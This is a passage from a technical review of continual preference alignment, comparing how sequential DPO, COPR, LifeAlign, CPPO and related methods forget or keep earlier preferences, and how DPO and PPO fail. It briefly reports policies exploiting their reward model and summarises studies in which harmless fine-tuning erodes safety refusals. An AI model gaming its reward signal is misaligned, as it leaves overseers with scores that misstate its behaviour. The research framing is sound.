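in each direction, and Harmon and colleagues subtract it from both counts. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of answers turning wrong and 5% turning right. The formula puts 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 2% down to chance in each direction, which leaves 13% forgetting and 3% backward transfer. (The paper has a simpler example with the same accuracies and 10% raw forgetting. It gives the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

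The study applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of models and training methods. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some losses were failures to follow the answer format. For example, models trained heavily on code sometimes gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. A change from a right answer to a wrong one therefore does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

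The same count would work for preference pairs, using those whose margin changes sign. Bhandari and colleagues report how many pairs improved but not how many changed sign. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness had a net loss of 9.9 points on 1,000 pairs, so at least 99 pairs went from a positive margin to a non-positive one, and the true number could be much higher. Chance also matters more when there are only two possible outcomes. Harmon and colleagues note that two sets of coin tosses would show 25% forgetting.

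### Do new gradients oppose old ones?

Forgetting may happen because the new preference pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the old one. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces conflicts between preferences to gradients that are not orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

Bhandari and colleagues tested this explanation. At five to eight points during each second stage, they computed the gradient of the new loss and the gradient of the loss on a fixed batch of pairs for the earlier preference. They took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. Each of the eight runs had an average cosine between −0.007 and +0.028. The run that lost the most helpfulness averaged −0.007, so there was no sign that the two gradients strongly opposed each other.

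However, nearly orthogonal steps can still do damage if the old loss curves steeply. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, show that near a minimum of the old loss, the increase from later training is roughly

½ × curvature × distance²

where the curvature is measured along the direction of movement. In the HH-RLHF run that lost helpfulness, the second stage moved the LoRA weights a distance of about 4.5. Suppose the old loss depends on only one direction, and the movement is almost orthogonal to it, with a cosine of 0.007. The weights then move 4.5 × 0.007 = 0.031 along the sensitive direction. If the curvature there is 400, the old loss rises by ½ × 400 × 0.031² = 0.19. That is about how much the DPO loss on a pair rises when its margin falls from 0.731 to 0.228. With a curvature of 4, the rise would be only 0.002.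 (Both curvatures are invented, since nobody has measured them for this model.) In this example the two gradients have a cosine of −0.007 all the way, so measuring more often would not reveal the problem.

The direction of training can also change as it proceeds. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse fine-tuning that starts orthogonal to the directions on which safety depends. If the curvature of the new loss bends the path towards those directions, the distance moved along them grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training, doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. This result assumes that the path bends in this way, which they did not measure because it would have taken too much computation. In their experiments, a related measure of overlap with the sensitive directions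 mostly distinguished harmful from harmless datasets when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA.

The cosines also might not reveal opposition even if it existed, because the gradient from a small batch largely reflects the particular examples in it. If only a tenth of each gradient's length comes from the preference and the rest is unrelated noise, two exactly opposite preferences would give a cosine of −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01. The UltraFeedback results suggest that this is a real problem. Training on either of its preferences greatly improved the other, yet the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. Since the cosines did not show this strong agreement, they could also fail to show disagreement. Comparing two batches for the same preference would show how large a cosine to expect.

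Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage moved the LoRA weights at right angles to the weights left by the first. This is little evidence about what the model learned in the first stage, because those weights were still mostly their random starting values. LoRA normally fills one of each pair of matrices with random numbers at the start, which gives the weights of an adapter this size a vector length of about 48.9. After stage 1, the adapters' lengths were all between 48.8 and 49.4, however long the training.

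Preferences may also interfere with each other in ways that gradients over LoRA weights do not capture. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied reward models rather than policies. They found that helpfulness and harmlessness share many neurons, and that neurons that promote one often suppress the other.

Experiments with supervised fine-tuning give stronger evidence that gradient conflict is not the main cause. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of harmless examples. They chose some sets for high conflict with the safety gradient, some for low conflict and some at random, and all damaged safety to a similar degree. Conflict was not necessary for the damage here, though it may worsen the damage in other cases.

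### Evidence from what models write

The results from Bhandari and colleagues come from one model with 8 billion parameters, trained with LoRA in only two stages. The larger drops in accuracy are too big to be explained by the number of test pairs, but the paper lists a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would differ in another run. The tests also scored fixed responses rather than the model's own answers.

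*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) avoids some of these limits. Plaut ran sequential DPO on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using three seeds, and scored their actions in simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication without giving the amount, and the safe action is to check or ask rather than guess. As in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, training used LoRA and a moving reference.

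To measure how much safety survived helpfulness training, Plaut used a model trained only on helpfulness as the baseline:

persistence = [safety(both stages) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

A value of 1 means the second stage did no harm, and 0 means it left the model no safer than it would have been without safety training. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, the same measure for helpfulness averaged only 0.04 to 0.11, depending on beta. The moving reference cannot explain this difference, because both orders used it. Plaut has not ruled out the possibility that the helpfulness training was weak.

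Harmlessness also outlasted helpfulness in both datasets where Bhandari and colleagues tested the two. But some of the lost helpfulness may have little to do with training order. Safer models tended to be less helpful across all of Plaut's training set-ups, and a model trained on both goals at once fell on the same trend line. Fewer pairs were suitable for that joint training, so the comparison was not entirely fair.

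Longer sequences can do more damage. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on six preference datasets in turn and used another language model to judge its answers. With no protection against forgetting, backward transfer was −9.2 points, and the final average score was 39.7, compared with 54.8 for models trained on each dataset separately. Forgetting accounts for about half of this gap. The scores imply that the model averaged 47.4 on each dataset immediately after training on it, so it also learned new preferences less well than a fresh model would. Each stage included SFT at 20 times the learning rate of the DPO that followed, so the result does not show how much damage DPO would do alone.

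SFT can damage safety quickly. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. This contrasts sharply with Plaut's result, but the two studies differ in their training data and definition of safety as well as in their training method.

The refusals that Guo and colleagues' models had lost were also easy to recover. The network still contained signs of refusal, though signs of compliance had become stronger. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights, and training on a few safety examples restored the refusals.

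## Methods that protect earlier preferences

If a few old examples can restore lost behaviour, it makes sense to mix them into later training before anything is lost. Most methods for protecting earlier preferences do this, though they use the old examples in different ways. Some also limit how the weights can change.

### Replay and the growing margin

Replay is easy to add to DPO, since a developer only has to mix a small share of the old pairs, say 5%, into each new dataset. Li and colleagues tested replay in their six-dataset experiment with Qwen by drawing a fifth of the data in each later stage from a store of up to 3,000 old examples. The final model scored 49.1 with their language-model judge, compared with 39.7 for a model trained without protection. (The 39.7 may be too low, because the scores they list for the six datasets average 44.5.) Backward transfer improved from −9.2 to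 −6.7, so replay reduced forgetting, but most of it remained.

*COPR* warns that DPO will overfit the few pairs a developer has kept, because each replay widens their margins further. The severity should depend on whether the reference model stays fixed or is reset to the current model at each stage. If each training step raises a pair's margin in proportion to its gradient weight, sigmoid(−margin), and nothing else changes the margin, then going from 0 to 3 takes 22 units of training, where one unit would raise the margin by 1 at full weight. Going from 3 to 6 takes another 386 units, so with a fixed reference the margin almost stops growing. With a reset reference, the margin starts again from 0 at every stage, and the same 22 units add another 3 each time. At a beta of 0.1, this widens the log-probability gap between the two responses by 30 nats per stage.

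The later version of *COPR*, published at the ACL conference in 2025, tracked the stored pairs during training on three tasks. DPO with replay kept widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Its output was also repetitive, scoring 0.42 on a measure of how many two-word phrases are distinct, compared with 0.66 for the paper's proposed method and 0.69 for human text. The paper doesn't give a figure for DPO without replay, so it is unclear how much of the repetition comes from replay and how much from DPO itself.

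### COPR: a fixed target for every response

COPR, which stands for continual optimal policy regularisation, trains towards a fixed target instead. It starts from the formula for the best policy with a moving reference, but considers only the responses that people ranked for a prompt, which avoids the sum over all possible responses. The target for each one is

target(y) = π_(t−1)(y|x) × exp(A(y)/beta) / S(x)

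where S(x) adds up the numerator over the ranked responses, so that the targets sum to 1. A(y) is the response's advantage, meaning how much better it is than average.

COPR calculates the advantage from the ranking alone. In the 2024 preprint of *COPR*, the response in position j from the bottom, out of J responses, has an advantage of

A = (2j − J − 1) / J

This linear rule approximates the scores a reward model gives at the start of its training, when all scores are near zero. At that stage, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by about the same amount, so a response's score depends on how many others it beat. Four ranked responses get advantages of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. If the previous policy assigned them equal probabilities and beta is 1, their target probabilities are 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46.

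In a pair of responses, the rejected one has an advantage of −0.5 and the chosen one has an advantage of 0.5. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and beta is 1, the target probability for the chosen one is sigmoid(1) = 0.731. If the policy's probability rises above this target, the loss pushes it back down, no matter how many times the pair is repeated in training.

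This target always corresponds to a DPO margin of 1, measured from the previous policy. IPO's target is a margin of 0.5, so the two methods have similar targets on pairs. The target likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one also depends heavily on where the policy starts. If the previous policy was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response, the target with beta at 1 still leaves that response 368 times as likely as the chosen one. With beta at 0.1, the target makes the chosen response 22 times as likely as the rejected one.

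The 2025 version of *COPR* replaces the fixed advantages with random ones. The two responses in a pair now get −r and r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1 that is more often small than large. If the responses are equally likely and beta is 1, the target is sigmoid(2r), which lies between 0.5 and 0.88 and averages about 0.65. Like the old rule, this keeps the targets from becoming extreme. But r doesn't depend on how strongly people preferred the response, so two equally clear preferences can get quite different targets.

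The two versions also use different losses. The preprint minimises a KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the targets. The later version averages the squared differences between their logs, because the KL divergence gives little weight to a good response that the policy rarely writes. If the policy gives each response in a pair a share of 0.5 and the targets are 0.731 and 0.269, the later version's loss is 0.26. Both losses compare only relative probabilities, so the policy could match the targets while making every ranked response less likely. COPR adds an SFT loss on the top response to prevent this.

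To protect earlier preferences, COPR stores some examples from each old task along with their targets. During a new stage, the policy should stay at least as close to the old targets as it was when the stage began. COPR enforces this with a multiplier, λ, for each old task. The multiplier rises while the policy is further from the old targets than it was at the start, and falls while it is closer. Training minimises

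[new loss + sum of λ_i × (distance from old targets i − starting distance i)] / (1 + sum of λ_i)

With one old task, the old and new preferences have equal weight when λ is 1, and the old preference has three quarters of the weight when λ is 3.

### COPR's results

The main test trains Llama 7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A separate automatic scorer grades each task from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the average drop from an earlier task's best score to its final score. The methods with replay keep 5% of the old data, as COPR does. The table also includes elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

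| Method | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, retrained on all data | 0.786 | Not given |
| COPR, 2025 version | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| COPR, 2024 preprint | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| IPO with replay | 0.736 | 0.028 |
| SFT with EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.725 | 0.018 |

In the preprint, COPR has a better average than DPO with replay but forgets slightly more. In the 2025 version, COPR does better on both measures. The DPO figures are the same in both versions, so only COPR's results changed.

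A difference of 0.005 in forgetting is too small to rely on. In the preprint's other tests, COPR forgot less when it stored 2% of the old data (0.022) than when it stored 5% (0.029), probably by chance. Forgetting also varied between 0.027 and 0.049 depending on the order of the tasks. The lead in average score is more convincing.

Retraining with RLHF on all the data did at least slightly better than COPR on each task. The largest gap for the 2025 version of COPR was 0.012, while the retrained model's scores varied by about 0.04 to 0.07 between runs. COPR therefore came close to full retraining without needing all the old data.

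Models trained with EWC or RRHF forgot the least but had low final scores, because they learned less from each task and so had less to forget.

More surprisingly, IPO did worse than DPO on both measures, even though its finite target should suit replay. This evidence is weak, because the appendix of *COPR* describes its IPO baseline in terms that fit a different ranking loss. Still, a finite target alone may not improve retention.

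The 2025 paper also reports results for COPR with parts removed one at a time. Without any constraint from old examples, the average score falls to 0.712 and forgetting rises to 0.056. Replacing the constraints with ordinary replay gives 0.752 and 0.025, close to DPO with replay. Keeping the constraints but fixing λ at 1 gives 0.759 and 0.028. So using some old examples accounts for most of the benefit, and the adaptive constraints add a smaller but useful amount.

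The three tasks don't conflict with one another. Summarising a Reddit post well doesn't stop a model from writing a cheerful film review, so the test mainly measures whether a model keeps several skills. A second test in the 2025 paper is closer to a change of preferences within one task. It divides a dataset of people's preferences about online answers into three groups of topics. On this test, COPR had a forgetting score of 0.001 and an average score of 0.877, compared with 0.021 and 0.858 for DPO with replay. CPPO, an RL-based method, had the highest average score, at 0.890.

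GPT-4 and human raters also rated COPR's answers above those of DPO with replay, but the human ratings are modified versions of GPT-4's, so the two sets are not independent.

### LifeAlign: a gentler loss and edited updates

Li and colleagues designed LifeAlign, which combines replay with two further protections. The first is a change to the DPO loss. With p = sigmoid(margin), the loss for a pair is

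loss = −(1 − p)² × log p

The extra factor shrinks as the policy learns the pair. The table compares the resulting gradient weights with those of DPO.

| Margin | DPO | LifeAlign |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 1.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |

At a margin of 3, LifeAlign's gradient is about 150 times weaker than DPO's. The loss still sets no finite target for the margin, but in practice the margin of a replayed pair almost stops changing. At a margin of 0, LifeAlign's loss is a quarter of DPO's and its gradient is about 60% as strong, so it is not quite accurate to describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's on pairs the model has not learned, as Li and colleagues do.

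The benefit depends on keeping the reference model fixed. If it were updated at every stage, replayed pairs would start again at a margin of 0, with the same loss as new pairs.

The second protection edits the LoRA update after each stage, before adding it to the model. It has two steps.

The first is a low-rank filter. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix in the update into separate directions of change, each with a singular value that measures its size. LifeAlign keeps directions, starting with the largest, until they account for at least 90% of the sum of squared singular values. For example, if the singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 14.25. The first two contribute 13, or 91%, so LifeAlign keeps those two directions and discards the others as noise.

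In the second step, LifeAlign finds the part of the new update that lies in the space spanned by updates from earlier stages, halves that part, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if that part has a length of 3 and the rest has a length of 4, the lengths become 1.5 and 4.

An update that strengthens an old preference could overlap with the old update as much as one that weakens it, so the overlapping part need not be a conflict, as Li and colleagues call it. LifeAlign halves the overlapping part in both cases.

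### LifeAlign's results

The table shows the results on the six datasets. The first two columns average the BLEU, ROUGE and language-model judge scores, and the final column uses only the judge scores.

| Method | Backward transfer, average | Final score, average | Final score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data together | Not applicable | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.7 | 57.4 |
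| Replay | −4.46 | 32.2 | 49.1 |
| CPPO | −8.40 | 25.9 | 46.1 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.1 | 46.2 |
| Sequential training | −13.36 | 22.3 | 39.7 |
| L2P | +1.85 | 18.8 | 34.0 |

LifeAlign did about as well as training on all the data together. L2P, which keeps a separate pool of learned prompts, had the best backward transfer but the worst final score. High backward transfer is therefore of little use unless the model also learns each task well.

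BLEU and ROUGE are poor measures of alignment because they count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Two polite refusals can share few words, and a harmful answer can repeat much of a harmless one. On the HH-RLHF harmlessness data, for example, replay had about twice the BLEU score of unprotected sequential training (13.0 and 6.4), but the judge rated replay slightly lower (47.9 and 50.2). BLEU also makes forgetting look worse. Backward transfer for sequential training was −19.1 by BLEU and −9.2 by the judge's ratings.

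LifeAlign keeps its advantage when only the judge's scores are counted. Its backward transfer was +1.3, compared with −6.7 for replay. Most of its lead in final score came from two datasets, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (46.5, compared with 31.8 for replay) and Safe-RLHF (64.7, compared with 47.0). The only judge was a DeepSeek model, with instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for each dataset.

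They also tested the two parts of LifeAlign separately:

| New loss | Edited updates | Backward transfer, average | Final score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −4.98 | 49.1 |
| Yes | No | −2.49 | 51.8 |
| No | Yes | −0.41 | 55.6 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.91 | 57.4 |

Editing the updates accounts for most of the gain. On its own, it raises the judge's score by 6.5 points, while the new loss on its own raises it by 2.7. The ablation doesn't test the low-rank filter and the halving of the overlap separately. In a further test, both settings affected performance, which was best when LifeAlign kept 90% of the squared singular values and half of the overlap.

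LifeAlign's lead over replay is smaller on other models. According to the judge, it finished 8.3 points ahead on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.7 on Mistral 7B, where it also had negative backward transfer (−1.7). The Qwen results therefore probably overstate what a developer could expect from another model.

### CPPO: retention within reinforcement learning

RL needs similar protections. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, adapt PPO for a model that learns from a sequence of preference datasets when the old data are no longer available. (Continual Policy Optimization, which *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tests on vision-language models, is a different method.)

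CPPO adds a retention penalty to the usual PPO objective. For each token in a sampled response, the penalty is

(log π(token) − log π_previous(token))²

This penalty uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote, so for a batch of 512 summaries of 50 tokens each, CPPO has to store 25,600 numbers. A full KL divergence over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require storing 1.28 billion.

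A uniform penalty would preserve bad habits as well as good ones, so CPPO gives each response two weights, one for learning from its reward and one for retaining its current probability. The weights depend on whether the response's probability and reward are unusually high or low for the batch:

| Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
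| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Either one normal | Any | 1 | 1 |

CPPO gives each response two weights, which set how much it learns from the response and how much it does to preserve it. For example, a response that the policy often writes but that earns a low reward should become rarer, so CPPO learns more from it and does less to preserve it. One version sets the weights by a fixed formula, while another learns them for each response and discards them after the batch.

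Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other subjects. The policy was a small GPT-2 model. A larger reward model, trained on all the preferences, gave the final scores.

| Method | Score after first domain | Final score, both domains | Change on first domain during second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in sequence | 2.63 | 2.50 | −0.14 |
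| RLHF, retrained on both domains | 2.63 | 2.67 | −0.06 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.83 | 2.80 | −0.04 |
| CPPO with learned weights | 3.18 | 3.21 | +0.16 |

CPPO's score on the first domain rose during the second stage. That isn't very surprising, since people probably want similar things from summaries about relationships and about cooking. CPPO was already 0.55 points ahead of PPO after the first domain, when it had no earlier preferences to protect. Much of its final lead therefore comes from learning better within each stage.

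The selective weights seem to matter. When Zhang and colleagues fixed every retention weight at 1, the score after the first domain fell to 2.48, below ordinary PPO's score. When they removed the penalty but kept the learning weights, the score fell to 2.01.

The scores may overstate how good the summaries are. The larger reward model scored CPPO's summaries at 3.21, higher than the 2.90 it gave summaries written by people. In a separate evaluation of 100 posts, which used a larger GPT-2 policy, people rated the human summaries highest at 4.90, followed by CPPO's at 4.73 and PPO's at 4.37.

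CPPO must also protect its reward model from forgetting, because that model trains on one dataset after another too. After the second stage, the reward model's accuracy on the first domain had fallen from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a penalty on changes to important weights, it fell only to 72.0%. *COPR* attributes CPPO's weaker results on the three different tasks to its reward model. CPPO averaged 0.742 on those tasks, with a forgetting score of 0.031. It also forgot a lot on LifeAlign's six datasets. CPPO seems to work best when the subject changes but the task stays the same.

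### Sequential Preference Optimization

Another approach changes the loss on the new pairs and doesn't need to replay old ones. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, treat earlier rewards as constraints on each new stage. For a second stage, this leads to the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(new margin − α × old margin)

The new margin measures changes from the stage 1 policy. The old margin measures how much stage 1 widened the gap between the same pair of responses, relative to the original model. The number α sets how strongly to protect the first preference.

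Suppose α is 0.5 and training on the second preference has just begun, so the new margin is 0. A pair with an old margin of 2 from stage 1, where the two preferences agree, has a gradient weight of sigmoid(1) = 0.73. A pair with an old margin of −2, where they conflict, has a weight of sigmoid(−1) = 0.27. Ordinary DPO would use 0.5 for both. The method therefore makes smaller updates on conflicting pairs, but those updates still weaken the old preference on them.

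In the ideal case, the first reward counts 1 + α times in the final policy. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO with a moving reference, which already counts the first reward once. If α is −1, the two margins add up to the total change from the original model, so the loss becomes DPO with a fixed reference and the first reward no longer affects the final policy. Lou and colleagues use only positive values, which give the first preference extra weight.

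They compared their method with plain sequential DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Llama 2. With the 7-billion-parameter model, their method did better on helpfulness, winning about 80% of comparisons, but worse on harmlessness, winning about 41%. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it did better on both, winning about 82% on helpfulness and 54% to 58% on harmlessness.

Lou and colleagues say that the method needs no extra computation for the earlier models, because developers can store those models' probabilities from previous rounds. This holds when every round uses the same responses with different labels, as in the paper's main dataset. If a round adds new responses, developers have to run all the earlier models on them.

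### Fast and slow learners

*Online DPO* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains two LoRA modules on the same preference data, updating one more often than the other. The fast module's training adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards separating the two responses in each pair more widely than the slow module does, while the slow module is rewarded for the opposite. If the slow module reaches a lower DPO loss, the two swap roles.

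OFS-DPO is meant to help the model adapt quickly. Its extra term keeps the gradient strong after DPO's own gradient has faded, the reverse of what LifeAlign does. The term could therefore worsen the problem of growing margins if a developer also replayed old pairs.

An extension called COFS-DPO protects earlier preferences by training a module for each of two domains, keeping a random sample of preference pairs from both, and searching for the weighted sum of the modules that works best on the combined samples. Searching for two weights should take much less computation than retraining the model. Qi and colleagues report that this clearly beat other methods on summaries from two domains. The approach depends on whether adding the modules preserves what each one learned, which becomes less certain as the number of domains grows.

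### Orthogonal gradient projection

Instead of editing an update after training, as LifeAlign does, a developer can edit each gradient during training. Orthogonal gradient projection removes the part of the new gradient that lies along directions important to earlier behaviour. If g is the gradient and u is a direction of length 1 to protect, the step uses

g − (g · u) × u

Removing the part of the gradient (3, 4) that lies along the protected direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The model still learns from the new data, but to a first approximation it doesn't move in the protected direction. Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this technique to safety training.

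The hard part is finding the right directions. In Bhandari and colleagues' run that lost the most helpfulness, the projection would have removed a component only 0.7% as long as the gradient. Gradients from small batches may also be too noisy to identify the directions that matter.

Related methods have had mixed results. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) changes a gradient when it would increase the loss on stored examples. GEM's average backward transfer on LifeAlign's six datasets was −11.90, much worse than replay's −4.46. O-LoRA, which trains each task's LoRA weights in a direction orthogonal to the earlier ones, scored −10.46. In the preprint of *COPR*, however, a version of GEM that needs less computation reduced an SFT model's forgetting from 0.043 to 0.013.

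Phi-DPO uses a DPO loss to reduce forgetting in continual learning generally. Unlike the methods above, it does not deal with changes in what people prefer.

### Storage, cost and outdated preferences

All these methods add something to ordinary sequential training. The last column of the table is partly inferred from how the methods work, because none of the experiments described above tested whether a developer could deliberately remove an old preference.

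| Method | What it must store | Main extra cost | How to drop an outdated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with replay | Some old pairs | Training on them again | Delete or relabel the pairs |
| COPR | Some old examples and their targets | Training on them again; adjusting multipliers | Delete the examples and their constraint |
| LifeAlign | Some old pairs and one update per stage | Replay; decomposing each update | Delete the pairs and exclude the old update from the comparison |
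| CPPO | The previous policy and a reward model | Sampling responses; updating the reward model | Update the reward model |
| Sequential Preference Optimization | Earlier models or their probabilities | Running earlier models on new responses | Set α to a negative value |
| COFS-DPO | Some old pairs and one module per domain | Training two modules; finding their weights | Give the old module a weight of zero |
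| Gradient projection | Protected directions, or old examples from which to compute them | Computing and applying the projection | Stop protecting the direction |

A developer without old examples, such as a hospital adapting a released model, would have to start with CPPO or a form of gradient projection that doesn't need the original data. CPPO needs the most compute of the options because it uses all of PPO's networks.

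If a method still protects a preference that the developer has reversed, the protection can work against the update. Suppose a company now wants its model to discuss a topic that the model used to refuse, but the old refusals are still in COPR's store. Every step towards the new behaviour takes the policy further from the old targets, so the multiplier, λ, rises and the new preference gets less and less weight. With λ at 9, the new preference would have only a tenth of the total weight.

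LifeAlign has a similar problem even after a developer deletes the old pairs. An update that exactly reverses an earlier one lies entirely in the space of old updates, so LifeAlign halves it, which leaves half of the old change in place. The developer would also need to remove the earlier update from the history that LifeAlign uses for comparison.

An earlier preference remains in the model when the developer stops protecting it. COPR bases its new targets on the previous policy, which still has the old preference, and the same is true of DPO with replay if the developer updates the reference model. The developer therefore needs comparisons that favour the new behaviour, as well as a store without outdated pairs. Relabelling the stored pairs provides some of these comparisons. Non-stationary DPO is a milder option that gives older pairs less weight.

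CPPO adapts more naturally in principle. Once the reward model gives the old refusals low scores, CPPO raises the learning weight and lowers the retention weight on any that the policy still generates often. But the reward model is also protected against forgetting, which may slow the change in its scores. CPPO will keep protecting the refusals as long as they score highly.

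## Stability during training: direct methods compared with reinforcement learning

A developer who frequently updates a model needs training runs that improve steadily and work the first time. Many people choose DPO over RL for this reason. DPO avoids several ways that PPO can fail, but it can fail in other ways, and its best-performing versions bring back much of what the original DPO removed from RL training.

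### The case for each approach

DPO works much like ordinary supervised training. The preference pairs stay the same throughout, so a developer can inspect them in advance, and two runs with different settings learn from identical data. DPO has one loss, and its main settings are beta, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. PPO needs these too, plus settings for the reward model, the value network, the sampling and the limit on each update. A PPO run also produces its own training data, so if the policy starts to write nonsense, its next updates will be based on that nonsense, which can't happen with fixed pairs.

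The main argument for RL is that it trains on the policy's own samples, so it can correct errors that arise during training. If a run accidentally raises the probability of a bad answer from 0.1% to 20%, the policy will write that answer in about one in five samples. A good reward model will give it a low score, and the next updates will make it rarer. DPO has no such correction, because an answer missing from the dataset does not appear in the loss, however likely it becomes. But RL's correction depends on the quality of the reward model, which is usually trained on the same preference pairs that DPO would use.

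### How reinforcement learning fails

PPO can be very sensitive to its settings. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from a basic version of PPO and added one improvement at a time. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases for checking answers. They also trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and scored it with a separate reward model.

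| Version | Introductory problems solved in five attempts | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 38.6% | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 0.718 |

In PPO, an advantage is how much better a response did than predicted, and normalising rescales the advantages within each batch. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, as in TR-DPO's soft updates. Basic PPO more than halved the model's success on programming problems, but on dialogue it worked almost as well as the best version, so settings that work well on one task can fail badly on another.

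Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, report a similarly unexpected result. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and a large reward model, and it averaged 65.8 across their benchmarks. When they added mathematics and coding prompts to the training mix, the average fell to 58.9, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change lowered Llama 2 13B's average by only 0.4 points. They note that the new prompts did not help, but do not explain the large drop for Llama 3 8B.

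Errors in the value network may also make PPO unstable. PPO estimates each token's advantage by comparing the network's predictions of the reward before and after the token. If the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the advantage should be +0.2. If the network wrongly predicts 0.8 before the token, the advantage becomes −0.1, and PPO makes a good token less likely. It is unclear how often such errors destabilise training, because the main comparisons of DPO and PPO do not measure them separately. GRPO avoids them by replacing the value network with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, but a prompt provides no training signal when all its responses get the same score.

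Finally, the policy can exploit the reward model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of a preference model, which compares two responses and here served as the reward model. Its accuracy declined during training as the policy's responses became less like those the preference model had learned from. Exploitation can also raise scores on one test while lowering them on others. When Ivison and colleagues trained with PPO for longer, scores on AlpacaEval rose, but scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell.

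### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.5 if the chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 3. The margin and loss are the same if the chosen response has lost 1 nat and the rejected one has lost 6, but the chosen response is then only 37% as likely as it was before training, and the probability it lost has gone to responses outside the pair.

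Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen even when DPO trains a model on a single prompt to prefer one single-word answer to another. Each prompt was a statement to agree or disagree with. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" all gained.

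If each response had its own adjustable score, training on a single pair would always make the chosen response more likely. In a language model, however, responses share weights. Imagine that one direction in the model's internal representation measures how negative a word is, and that "No" has a value of 2, "Never" 3 and "Yes" −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it along the difference between them, which is −1, so towards less negative words. A push of this size changes the scores behind the three probabilities by −2, −3 and +2. If "No" started at 80% and the other two at 10% each, "No" falls to 13%, "Never" falls to 0.6% and "Yes" rises to 87%. The loss has improved, since "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8 times. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one that Razin and colleagues derive.)

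For longer responses, their analysis leads to a score called CHES, which estimates how much a pair will contribute to the problem. Add up the model's internal representations at each token of a response, and call the totals H_chosen and H_rejected. Then

CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − |H_chosen|²

If H_chosen is (2, 0) and H_rejected is (3, 0), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If H_rejected is (0, 3) instead, the score is −4. High scores therefore go to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly. Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

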